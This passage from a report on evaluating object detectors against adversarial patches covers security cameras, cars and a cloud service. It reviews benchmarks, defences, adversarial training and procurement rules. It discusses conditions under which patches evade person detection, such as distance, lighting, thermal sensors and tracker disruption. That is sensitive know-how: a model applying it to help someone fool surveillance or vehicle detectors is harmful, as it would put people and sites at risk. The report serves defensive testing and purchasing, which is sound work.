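Robustness to adversarial patches also shows no clear pattern across detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made white-box patches for eleven detectors and measured average precision for people. Without any defence, Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, had the lowest score at 4.6. Faster R-CNN scored 46.4, but Mask R-CNN, which extends the same design, scored 28.9. The YOLO family seemed to improve with each version tested, from 21.7 for YOLOv2 to 65.1 for YOLOv7, but that trend would not have predicted the later YOLO11s's poor result in Liang and colleagues' comparison.

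*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison, testing 48 detectors against 23 physical attacks in a driving simulator. High accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness. Average recall fell by up to half for vehicles but by less than a fifth for people. Most of the attacks worked poorly against the newest detectors, which Lian and colleagues attribute to attack methods lagging behind detector design. They reused patterns that earlier researchers had produced, mostly for older models, so a good score partly reflects how new the detector is.

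### Why a black-box test can pass a weak model

Two detectors trained on similar photographs learn to rely on some of the same visual cues, and a pattern that suppresses a shared cue will work against both. A pattern may work against only one of them if it suppresses a cue that the other does not use or weighs differently.

A toy example shows what this does to a test. Suppose two detectors each add up evidence from two cues, the head and shoulders (h) and the legs (l), and report a person when the score is above 2:

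score A = 3h + l

score B = h + 3l

In a clean image both cues equal 1, so both detectors score 4. Suppose a patch can weaken the cues by 0.8 in total. The best patch against A weakens only the head and shoulders, which lowers A's score to 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6, and A no longer reports the person. B scores 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 on the same image and still reports the person. A laboratory that tested B with A's patch would therefore pass B, even though B is as vulnerable as A, because a patch that weakened the legs instead would lower B's score to 1.6 too.

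Real detectors behave similarly. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to generate attacks on each of seven detectors, with 500 images, and tested each attack on all seven. The table compares each detector's loss from the attack generated on it with its average loss from the attacks generated on the other six.

| Detector | White-box loss of mAP | Average loss from other models' attacks |
|---|---|---|
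| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Of the seven detectors, YOLOv3 with the MobileNet backbone did best against attacks made for other detectors and worst against attacks made for it. If a contract allowed a performance loss of at most 10%, six of the seven would pass the black-box test, but only DETR would pass the white-box test. DETR would also fail if the laboratory switched to the stronger attack by Jayasundara and colleagues.

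A shared backbone does not make an attack's transfer between detectors predictable. RetinaNet lost 19.1% of its mAP to an attack made using Faster R-CNN, while FCOS lost 6.6% and DETR lost 7.4%, although all four detectors used a ResNet-50 backbone.

If an attack transferred from another model does little damage, the tester may only have chosen the wrong source model. Winter and colleagues found that no attack in their benchmark seriously damaged DINO by transfer. But Jayasundara and colleagues made their attack on DETR and tried it on a version of DINO with the same ResNet-50 backbone, and the mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.2. An attacker who guesses which public model a product derives from could therefore do far more damage than the benchmark suggests.

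A black-box laboratory can also strengthen its test by using several models together to make the attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a version of Faster R-CNN that was not used to make the attacks lost 15.1% of its score when they were made with two models and 23.3% when they were made with four. Results also depend on the size of the objects in the test images. The large version of RTMDet lost 23.3% of its score on small objects and 8.3% on large ones, so a test set of people standing close to the camera would make it seem more robust than it is.

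Failing a black-box test is informative, but passing one is weak evidence of robustness. A buyer who cannot get a white-box test should at least ask which models the laboratory used to make the attack.

### Scores that look comparable

Researchers often describe their tests in the same words but measure different things. Even on clean images, DINO with the Swin-L backbone has an mAP of 89.6 in Winter and colleagues' benchmark and 56.8 in Jayasundara and colleagues' experiments. The scores differ mainly because the latter experiments use different photographs and average over stricter requirements for the overlap between boxes.

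The strength of a digital attack is also poorly defined. Papers usually state a limit, written ε, on the change to each pixel. Winter and colleagues found that in the EBAD attack ε limits the total change, while in the CAA attack it limits only the change at each step. In the OSFD attack, with ε set to 5, the maximum change was 7. A requirement that a detector withstand "ε = 10" could therefore mean quite different tests.

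An image can look altered even when the change to each pixel is kept small. OSFD had the smallest maximum pixel change in the benchmark, but its changes were nearly twice as noticeable as those of EBAD at ε = 10, according to a measure of visible difference designed to match human judgement.

Studies differ in what they count as success, as well as in the denominator they use. In the EBAD evaluation, an attack on an image succeeds when the targeted object gets the intended wrong label and its predicted box overlaps the true box by more than 0.3. Lian and colleagues instead compute a success rate from the fall in an overall score, such as average recall.

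An attack that works at one image size can fail at another. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, a recent attack designed for transformer detectors, on DETR. The detector's mAP was 13.2 when it received the attacked image at the size used to make the attack, but 66.6 when the researchers first resized the image to its original dimensions. They dropped AFOG from their benchmark for this reason, while Jayasundara and colleagues treat it as the strongest earlier attack. A result obtained at one image size may not hold for a camera that rescales its pictures before analysis.

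### Defences that find and remove patches

Many defences leave the detector unchanged and add a step that looks for a patch and erases or smooths it. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven patch defences on eleven detectors, using 13 attack methods, 94 patches and 94,000 images. Some patches hide people from the detector, and others make it report objects that are not there.

The defences ranked differently depending on the measure. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, which some earlier papers had treated as the main test. But NutNet did best at restoring the detection of people, raising the average precision across all detectors from 30.7 to 76.5. PAD was second at 76.1 but needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a live alarm. In photographs of printed patches, several other defences did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

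The benefit also depended on the detector. NutNet raised RetinaNet's score under attack from 25.8 to 82.8, but lowered YOLOv7's slightly, from 65.1 to 63.7. A supplier that quoted the average gain for a product built on YOLOv7 would be advertising an improvement its customers would not get.

None of these figures involves an adaptive attack. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches using knowledge of the defence, they found SAC, which cuts out the suspected patch, easy to bypass. PAD resisted these attacks well, which they attribute to a large, complex component that makes the attacker's optimisation difficult. That explanation is a reason for caution, because someone may find an easier way to optimise.

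*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same defences with patches designed to defeat both the detector and the defence. The table compares its Faster R-CNN scores with those from Zheng and colleagues. The two sets of scores come from different images and attacks, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Patches made for the detector (Zheng and colleagues) | Patches made for detector and defence (Li and colleagues) |
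|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |

NAPGuard and LGS do better than the other two in the middle column and worse in the last. Under the adaptive attack, the detector did worse with LGS, which smooths areas of sharp contrast, than it had with no defence. A purchaser who used a non-adaptive test to choose among these products would probably have picked the wrong one.

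Defences that learn what a patch looks like also depend on their training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection and tested it on a type of patch not in that collection. SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3 to 22.4.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. The developer trains the model on attacked images with the correct labels, so that it learns to find the objects anyway. PBCAT, the method in Li and colleagues' paper, combines small patches with faint changes to the whole image.

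They tested it on three detectors with a patch and with two kinds of clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. All the attacks were white-box and digital. The figures are average precision for people, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and PBCAT on the right:

| Detector | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 77.6 | 0.2 → 60.2 | 0.3 → 56.4 |
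| FCOS | 53.9 → 58.0 | 0.0 → 55.1 | 0.1 → 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 56.3 | 0.3 → 16.8 | 2.8 → 56.8 |

These are large gains against clothing that had made people almost invisible to the detectors. On Faster R-CNN, none of the ten defences of other kinds in the same comparison scored above 6 against either outfit. But the method helped FCOS very little against the patch and helped DN-DETR, a transformer detector, least against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues used different training settings for Faster R-CNN than for the other two, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences. Results for an older method that trains only on faint changes show more clearly that a gain on one detector may not hold for another. The older method raised Faster R-CNN's score against the patch from 37.3 to 56.1 but lowered FCOS's from 53.9 to 29.9.

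Hardening Faster R-CNN did little harm to its ordinary accuracy. Its score on clean photographs of people fell from 96.2 to 95.4, and its score on clean rendered scenes rose from 86.4 to 92.5. If each point of average precision meant the same number of people detected, a loss of 0.8 points without a patch and a gain of 40.3 with one would make the hardened detector the better choice once about 2% of intruders wore such a patch. That is much lower than the 17% in the invented example used earlier to argue against hardening. Average precision is not a count of people, so 2% is only a rough guide, but this result weakens the objection that hardening must make ordinary detection too much worse.

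Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images attacked with OSFD. Its mAP on clean images fell from 75.8 to 73.5, while its mAP under OSFD rose from 6.6 to 69.1. Training on a strong version of another attack, EBAD, lowered clean mAP to 68.7 and raised mAP under OSFD to only 49.4. Training on a mixture of three parts OSFD to one part EBAD worked well against both attacks, with a clean mAP of 73.0. Training a detector for one known test can therefore leave it weak against other attacks, so a pass mark should cover at least two dissimilar attacks.

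Testing a hardened detector with patches made for another detector would also overstate its robustness. FCOS trained with PBCAT scored about 80 against patches made for the hardened Faster R-CNN, but 58 against patches made for itself.

Many camera suppliers cannot readily use PBCAT yet. Li and colleagues did not apply it to the YOLO family because it needs an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for those detectors. They expect it to work there too, but someone would first have to train the backbone.

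### What certified defences guarantee

Adaptive attacks that stay within stated limits cannot defeat a certified defence, because a mathematical argument covers every possible pattern. The certified defence ObjectSeeker repeatedly hides part of the image and runs the detector on the rest. If the hidden part contains the whole patch, the pattern cannot influence that run. For example, if someone wears a patch on the chest and the software hides everything above the waist, a detector that can recognise the person from the legs alone will do so whatever the patch shows.

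DetectorGuard uses a separate, more robust classifier to check for objects where the detector has reported none. If the classifier finds one, the system flags a possible attack. This guarantees that an adversarial patch will not go unnoticed, which may be enough for a guarded site.

Unlike the formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2, this kind of proof does not require anyone to describe the printer's colours or the folds in the cloth, because it holds for any content of the patch. It does require an assumption about the number of patches and their maximum size. Clothing that covers the whole body leaves no clean part for the detector to recognise, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

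The guarantee also applies only to some people. If a detector cannot recognise someone from the legs alone, the proof fails for that person in that image. Researchers can measure the share of people in a set of labelled test images for whom the proof holds, and a pass mark could use this share. Unlike with any attack test, two competent laboratories with the same model and images should get the same figure, but it would apply only to that model and those images.

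Certified defences perform worse in practice than the better uncertified ones. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch per person, average precision was 32.2 with no defence, 69.2 and 68.5 with the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, and 87.4 with the uncertified NutNet. These scores come from one attack and don't show how much NutNet's score would fall against an attacker who had studied it. The computation ObjectSeeker needs rises exponentially with the number of patches, and the comparison has no result for either certified defence with three patches. Li and colleagues consider certified methods too slow and limited to very small changes. Certified defences are therefore a poor basis for a requirement on today's live cameras.

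### Model versions, updates and product lines

A model's name does not identify what a laboratory tested, because implementations with the same name can respond differently to the same attack. Winter and colleagues examined an older attack made on one implementation of YOLOv3, where it cut the mAP from 78.7 to 1.9. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the same attack images cut the mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5. Nguyen and colleagues add that software libraries offer different trained weights for the same design and sometimes replace them.

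A useful test report has to identify the exact model file, the software that runs it, the image size, the confidence threshold and any added defence. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether an installed camera uses the detector that passed.

An update to the model should void the result until someone repeats the test. The extra training on ordinary images left YOLOv3's clean score at 75.8 but more than doubled its score under one attack, and another update could just as easily lower it. The usual acceptance check after an update confirms only that ordinary accuracy has not dropped, so it would not detect either change. A hardened detector may lose its robustness particularly easily. When Winter and colleagues cut the share of attacked images in one training set from 100% to 25%, the detector's mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while it gained about 2 points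 on clean images. A supplier that retrains such a detector on ordinary customer footage might get a similar result.

The repeat test also needs new attack images. Winter and colleagues appear to have reused images made for the original YOLOv3. If so, part of the improvement after retraining may only reflect that the images were made for a different version of the model. A supplier could likewise pass a repeat test that used old images, without making the detector any harder to attack.

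For the same reason, one score can't cover a whole product line. A manufacturer might put a compact detector in its cheapest camera and a larger one in a server that analyses many feeds. In the white-box test, YOLOv3 lost 43.4% of its mAP with MobileNet, a backbone for small devices, and 22.8% with the larger Darknet backbone. If the manufacturer tested only the server and advertised the result for the whole range, buyers of the cheap camera would be relying on a figure for a different model.

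Digital tests can be fast enough to run on every version. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, OSFD averaged 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, so attacking 1,000 images would take about 12 hours. A supplier could run such a test on its own model overnight before each release, and reserve slower tests with printed patches for major changes.

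## Whether laboratory results hold at a distance, at night and over time

A supplier can test overnight how a detector handles altered image files, but an installed camera films a printed pattern from across a yard, often in poor light, for hundreds of frames in a row. Specialists who would test ordinary performance first expect most attacks to fail in these conditions. Supporters of attack tests answer that some attacks still work, and that a buyer cannot know which ones without trying them. Which group the published measurements support depends on the condition tested.

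### Distance and size in the image

A printed patch shrinks in the picture as its wearer moves away. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a patch 40 cm wide spans about 192 pixels at 2 m, 43 at 9 m and 13 at 30 m. If the software then reduces the image to 640 pixels across, as many detectors require, the patch is only about 4 pixels wide at 30 m. It still covers the same share of the person, but its pattern has blurred into a few blocks of colour.

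Researchers mostly test at short distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a printed patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m, which it calls moderate distances. They are moderate for a door-entry camera but short for one that watches a yard.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a more repeatable test over a longer range. The researchers placed life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed each patch on a flat screen at the cut-out. Pose, clothing, position and light therefore stayed the same for every patch. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. As controls, they also filmed a blank screen and a screen showing random noise.

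The patches, made for YOLOv2, generally weakened with distance, but some results jumped sharply against the trend, so a tester who filmed at only two or three distances could draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers measured the detector's average confidence, so the results do not show how many people it would have missed. Showing the patches on a screen also excluded the effects of printing and the differences between prints. In further trials with real people who moved and turned, the patches only partly succeeded. The researchers also tried physical patches on detectors other than YOLOv2, but left out the results because the patches transferred too poorly. If other teams do the same, the published record makes physical black-box attacks look more reliable than they are.

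Two other studies suggest that patches are sensitive to scale. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), patches that worked digitally on overhead images failed when the researchers printed them and placed them in a real scene. The digital and physical tests used different sets of images, so scale is a plausible but unproven cause. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues note that patches made on images of about 600 pixels often perform poorly on images of 1,200 pixels or more, where each pedestrian fills a smaller part of the picture.

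However, greater distance does not always weaken an attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, printed three white-box attacks on stop signs, each made for a different YOLO version, and filmed them outdoors. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign:

| Distance | RP2 attack | SIB attack | FTE attack |
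|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |

RP2 would look unbeatable in a test at 27 m and nearly harmless in one at 7 m, possibly because a distant sign is already hard to detect and a small disturbance is enough to hide it. An intruder who walks towards a camera passes through the whole range, and the camera can detect them if the attack fails on any one stretch.

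Distance offers much less protection when the attacker can alter the video itself. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested this at TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, with daytime thermal footage of military and civilian vehicles. They made a single white-box perturbation from footage of vehicles at 1,500 m and added it to footage from other distances. It changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The detector's mAP fell from 86 to 9 at 1,000 m, from 69 to 15 at 2,500 m and from 40 to 1 at 4,000 m. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. A second perturbation, made from only two types of vehicle, lowered the average mAP for seven other types by 97%.

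This disturbance covers the whole frame and does not shrink as the vehicle drives away, which probably explains much of the difference from printed patches. But an attacker needs the model to create the disturbance and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it. For distant objects, the result therefore supports spending on device security before spending on tests with printed patterns.

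### Angle, light and the camera

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, printed a patch designed to suppress all detections by YOLOv3 on ordinary paper and put it in an indoor scene with six objects, including a bottle, a cup and a picture of a person. The patch still worked when they tilted it up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but not when they rotated it by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture, like a crooked painting. A patch on someone walking upright would usually stay within that rotation limit, but one on someone climbing a fence might not.

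The cut-out tests also covered vertical angles only up to 20 degrees. A camera 4 m up a pole looks down at a chest-high patch more steeply than that when the wearer is closer than about 7 m, so the tests do not match its view for most of their 2 to 9 m range.

Light matters at least as much as angle. REAP, a benchmark for patches on road signs, shows this on a large scale. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took 14,651 signs in real street photographs and worked out the perspective and lighting of each one, so that software could draw a patch onto the sign to match. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or misread under white-box attack, with one patch for each type of sign:

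| Detector | No patch | One patch, 25 × 25 cm | One patch, 25 × 50 cm | Two patches, 25 × 50 cm each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier work suggested. They also ran the usual, simpler test, in which drawn signs are pasted onto backgrounds. On a version of the benchmark with 11 classes of sign, the smallest patch's attack success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73.1% in the simple test and 39.2% in the realistic one. When they left out only the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. Errors in perspective made less difference.

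Even so, two large patches made Faster R-CNN fail on half the signs. Patches that size are conspicuous on a road sign, but on a jacket they could pass for a printed design. The finding that patches pose a smaller threat to sign detection therefore does not apply directly to the detection of people.

Schack and colleagues tested a printed patch against a detector in light from 4 to 61 lux, roughly from a very dim room to a modestly lit one, with the camera's exposure fixed. The patch worked about as well in dimmer light, but it stopped working altogether in bright light, when parts of the picture turned pure white. A digital version of the same brightness change did not reproduce this effect. Simulating coloured light also made the patch look far more harmful than it was. The detector's mAP was 40 under a real coloured lamp, but only 14 when the researchers imitated the lamp digitally as closely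 as they could.

This experiment covers one indoor scene, so it does not show what happens in a yard at night. Security cameras normally adjust their own exposure, and many switch in the dark to a black-and-white picture lit by an infrared lamp. Inks that look different in daylight can look alike under infrared, so a pattern that depends on colour may then lose its effect, which a test under dim white light would not reveal.

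A simulator makes comparisons fairer because a tester can change one condition and keep everything else the same. Lian and colleagues used a driving simulator to test each attack under the same weather, sun position, shadows and camera angle. A laboratory could compare suppliers' detectors this way before it films anything. But the simulated patterns are never printed or filmed through a real lens, so the scores are more useful for ranking detectors than for estimating how often an installed camera would fail.

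### From missed frames to missed alarms

A published success rate can include frames in which the detector still found the person. Cao and colleagues show images in which mAP dropped to nearly zero even though the detector missed nobody. The patch had split one box into several, or left a box around only the upper body, and none of these boxes overlapped the true box enough to count. They propose a stricter measure that treats a person as hidden only if no box touches them. By that measure, their attack succeeded on at most 52% of images against detectors it was not made for.

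The stricter measure suits a car, which should brake for any part of a pedestrian, better than it suits an alarm. Many alarm rules use the bottom edge of the box to judge where someone is standing. A box around only the head and shoulders puts that edge too high in the picture, so the software may place an intruder behind a line they have already crossed. The measure also counts an image as a successful attack if the patch hides any one person in it. If each of ten people in an image had an independent 5% chance of being hidden, about 40% of such images would count.

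Even a fairly measured miss rate for single frames does not show whether an alarm will sound. Suppose a patch makes the detector miss an intruder in half of all frames, and the alarm needs detections in any 3 of 10 consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, ten frames could produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of detections and misses. One contains no detections, 10 contain one and 45 contain two. The alarm would stay silent in those 56 cases and sound in the other 968, or about 95%.

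The length of a crossing would also help the defender. An intruder who crosses the yard in ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second, or 30 separate groups of ten. Even if the patch hid the intruder in 90% of frames, the alarm would fire in at least 88% of crossings. By this reasoning, almost no published attack would defeat an alarm.

Misses under attack are not independent, however. Two consecutive frames show nearly the same person, pattern and light, so whatever defeated the detector in one frame is usually still present in the next. The same 50% miss rate can therefore have very different results:

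| How the misses are distributed | What the alarm does |
|---|---|
| At random across frames | Fires almost at once for nearly everyone |
| Half the intruders in every frame, the other half in none | Never fires for half of them |
| Everyone for the first five seconds of a ten-second crossing | Fires for everyone, five seconds late |

Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, made a single faint disturbance for each video clip and added it unchanged to every frame. The study came from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which is interested in cameras that detect workers near hazards. The attack was white-box and digital, and the detector was Mask R-CNN. In seven scenes from a public surveillance dataset, averaging 795 frames each, the number of detection boxes fell to 6% of the number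 in the clean footage. In 15 clips of a street crossing in Michigan, it fell to 19%.

These figures count all boxes, including false ones, so they do not show whether any one person went undetected for the whole clip. The method assumes a fixed camera, and Jacob and colleagues leave tracking to future work. The result still undermines the coin-toss calculation, because the same disturbance was present in every frame and suppressed most detections. Other attacks in the comparison suppressed far fewer, and one left slightly more boxes than the clean footage had.

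In the settings Jia and colleagues examined, a tracker bridges gaps in detection of up to two seconds, so a pattern that works only intermittently may have no effect. However, Dela Cruz and colleagues describe printed patches that disrupt the identities a tracker assigns to people. This may matter little for a line-crossing alarm, since a person with the wrong identity still crosses the line. But a loitering alarm has to measure how long one identity stays in view. An alarm set to 60 seconds will never fire if the assigned identity changes every 40 seconds, even if the detector finds the person in every frame.

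### Colour, thermal and combined sensors

Since a thermal camera may not register a printed pattern, results for colour cameras are poor evidence about thermal ones. The TNO study measured how far digital disturbances carried over. Van Lier and colleagues trained one YOLOv3 detector for each of three kinds of footage and made a disturbance for each detector. The table shows the average loss of mAP:

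| Disturbance made for | Thermal, day | Thermal, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Thermal, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The disturbance made for visible light did almost nothing to the thermal detectors. Even with the same type of thermal sensor, an attack made for daytime lost more than half its effect at night. Each kind of footage had its own detector, so part of each drop may come from the change of detector rather than the change of sensor or time of day.

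Thermal cameras are still vulnerable, because attackers can design for heat as well. Dela Cruz and colleagues trace research from wearable thermal devices to patches, demonstrated in 2023, that affect visible and infrared cameras together. In 2026 another team presented clothing that affects both types of camera and that the wearer can activate when needed. A wearer could pass an ordinary check at the gate and activate the clothing later.

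Whether a second sensor helps also depends on how the system combines the two sensors' detections. Suppose that under attack the colour detector finds 40% of intruders and the thermal detector 90%, independently of each other. If either detector can raise the alarm, the system catches 94%. If both must agree, which an installer might choose to reduce false alarms, it catches only 36%, and a patch that works on one sensor can defeat the whole system. A test of the colour camera alone would give 40% for both installations.

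### Production cars and a cloud service

Few researchers have tested finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues later tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They developed their attacks on public research models, without access to the cars' software. They then drove towards altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons.

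The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, with three runs of each. The car recognised the sign in every run of 28 combinations and in no run of the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the papers that introduced them. Three runs are too few to judge one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. But the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 runs, which is strong evidence that they seldom worked on these cars.

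Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car model, which still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. One of the attacks had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, but it fooled this car in all three runs. The products were generally harder to fool than research models, but this car's stop-sign recognition was easier to fool. An average across products would have hidden this weakness from that car's drivers.

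Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the cars' resistance. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. When the researchers adjusted for this in their own outdoor measurements, RP2's white-box success fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%.

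Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the model that failed had it. The adjustment also multiplies the success rates for successive stretches of road as if they were independent. If an attack that works on one stretch is likely to work on the next, the true rate would be higher than 6.6%. Memory also makes a car easier to fool with false signs, because a single false detection is enough. For SIB, the adjusted white-box rate was 87.6% for making a sign appear, against 45.1% for hiding one. Intrusion alarms have a similar asymmetry, since an intruder has to stay hidden throughout, while someone trying to wear out the guards with false alarms needs to succeed only occasionally.

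The evidence on cloud services is weaker. In *Are Industrial ML Image Classifiers Robust to Withstand Adversarial Attacks on Videos?*, Chuprov, Mahajan and colleagues turned between 2% and 15% of the pixels white in each frame of 25 short dashcam videos, then sent the videos to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. In the original videos, Rekognition recognised traffic lights at 82.2% of the moments checked and road signs at 61.4%. With 2% of pixels white, its average confidence fell by about 10%, and recognition of both objects dropped sharply. With more white pixels, recognition fell as low as 51.9% for traffic lights and 11.3% for road signs.

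Chuprov and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but they chose the pixels at random, so it is more like a test for a faulty camera or a bad connection. They also saved the noisy videos with different compression from the originals, which may account for some of the loss in performance. They did not run a research model on the same videos, so the results cannot establish whether Rekognition is easier or harder to fool than a research model. Still, they show that a product can fail under disturbances that take no expertise to create, which supports testing ordinary performance first.

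None of these products is an intrusion alarm, which has to detect people rather than signs of known shape. The car results are a good reason to distrust success rates from research models, but a buyer cannot use them to predict how a particular alarm would perform.

### Conditions a test has to state

Dela Cruz and colleagues say a convincing evaluation should cover whether the failure lasts over time, whether it affects all the sensors in use, whether it survives changes of camera and distance, and whether someone could realistically wear or carry the attack. They also arrange tests in five stages. The first is a digital test of one model, and the second is a short-range physical test. The third adds different distances and cameras, the fourth adds tracking over many frames, and the fifth adds thermal sensors and attacks that the wearer can switch on. They say most papers cover only the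 early stages.

For a security camera, a test report would need more detail than this. The difficulty levels in IEC 62676-6 give a tester names for conditions such as night and shake, but an attack result also depends on settings that those names leave open:

| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Distance | The range covered, and the person's height in pixels at each end |
| Angle | Camera height, the person's route, and any rotation of the pattern |
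| Light | Light level and source, and whether the camera sets its own exposure |
| Pattern | Size, material, and whether the tester printed it or used a screen |
| Camera | Model, resolution, compression, and any resizing before detection |
| Sensors | Colour, infrared-lit or thermal, and whether one or all must detect the person |
| Time | Frame rate, alarm rule, longest run of missed frames, and delay before the alarm |
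| Comparison | Results for the same route in ordinary clothes and with a plain panel |
| Repeats | Number of passes in each condition |

A tester can cover every distance from 40 m to 5 m in one pass by filming a person walking toward the camera. Three lighting conditions, three routes and three outfits make 27 combinations, and repeating each ten times takes 270 passes. That is several days' work for one camera, and it still gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate for each combination. If the alarm sounded in all ten passes for one combination, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

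## Why buyers seldom ask for attack tests

Several days of filming to test one camera model is a small expense for a government that buys cameras by the thousand. But the main US and EU purchasing rules and templates do not require civilian buyers to commission an attack test, and only US defence rules come close to requiring one. These documents show what officials must or may ask for, but individual tenders can go further, and the documents do not show how often they have.

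### What civilian purchasing rules cover

The strictest US rule on security cameras concerns who made them. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 restricts equipment from several Chinese companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for video surveillance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021) applies the ban to federal contracts. Since August 2019, federal agencies have been barred, with limited exceptions, from buying systems that depend on these companies' cameras for purposes such as guarding government buildings or critical infrastructure. Since August 2020, they have also had to refuse contracts with companies that use such systems, even when the contract is for unrelated work.

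The ban deals with the risk that a manufacturer or its government could misuse the equipment. It includes no performance test, so an agency could replace a banned camera with a permitted one whose detector is easier to fool. The ban is also much simpler to apply than an attack test, because a contractor can usually find the maker's name on an invoice, and the clause defines a "reasonable inquiry" as one that needs no audit.

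*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, covers the performance of AI systems bought through federal tenders issued from 30 September 2025. Agencies must test the systems that bidders offer, as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep evaluating a system after they buy it. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the system will encounter in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

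Keeping the test footage hidden stops a supplier from training its detector on it. But the memorandum doesn't mention adversarial inputs, and footage of an ordinary week at the site would probably contain no adversarial patches. An agency could add patches under the same provision if it expected attackers, but it would have to think of this itself.

Many cameras may also fall outside the memorandum, which exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency deciding whether a product qualifies considers whether it is widely available and has substantial functions other than AI. A standard camera with built-in person detection might be exempt because it also records video. Analytics software bought separately probably would not be exempt, even if it used the same detector.

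The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) mention adversarial examples by name. The clauses are a voluntary template, which the Commission describes as a working document. A public buyer attaches them to its main contract and fills in the annexes. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annex on robustness and cybersecurity repeats the AI Act's wording, under which measures against adversarial examples may be included "where appropriate", and the buyer must describe those measures. The clauses also require the supplier to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A buyer could therefore include a limit on attack success, but the template does not suggest one.

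In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the clauses' article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". He thinks very few public buyers have the skill to fill in the annexes. The rest will probably refer to a standard, negotiate with the supplier or ask bidders to propose their own levels. For attack tests, referring to a standard adds little while the standards contain no limits, and asking bidders to propose levels lets each one choose an easy attack. He argues that buyers need a library of worked-out options for each annex.

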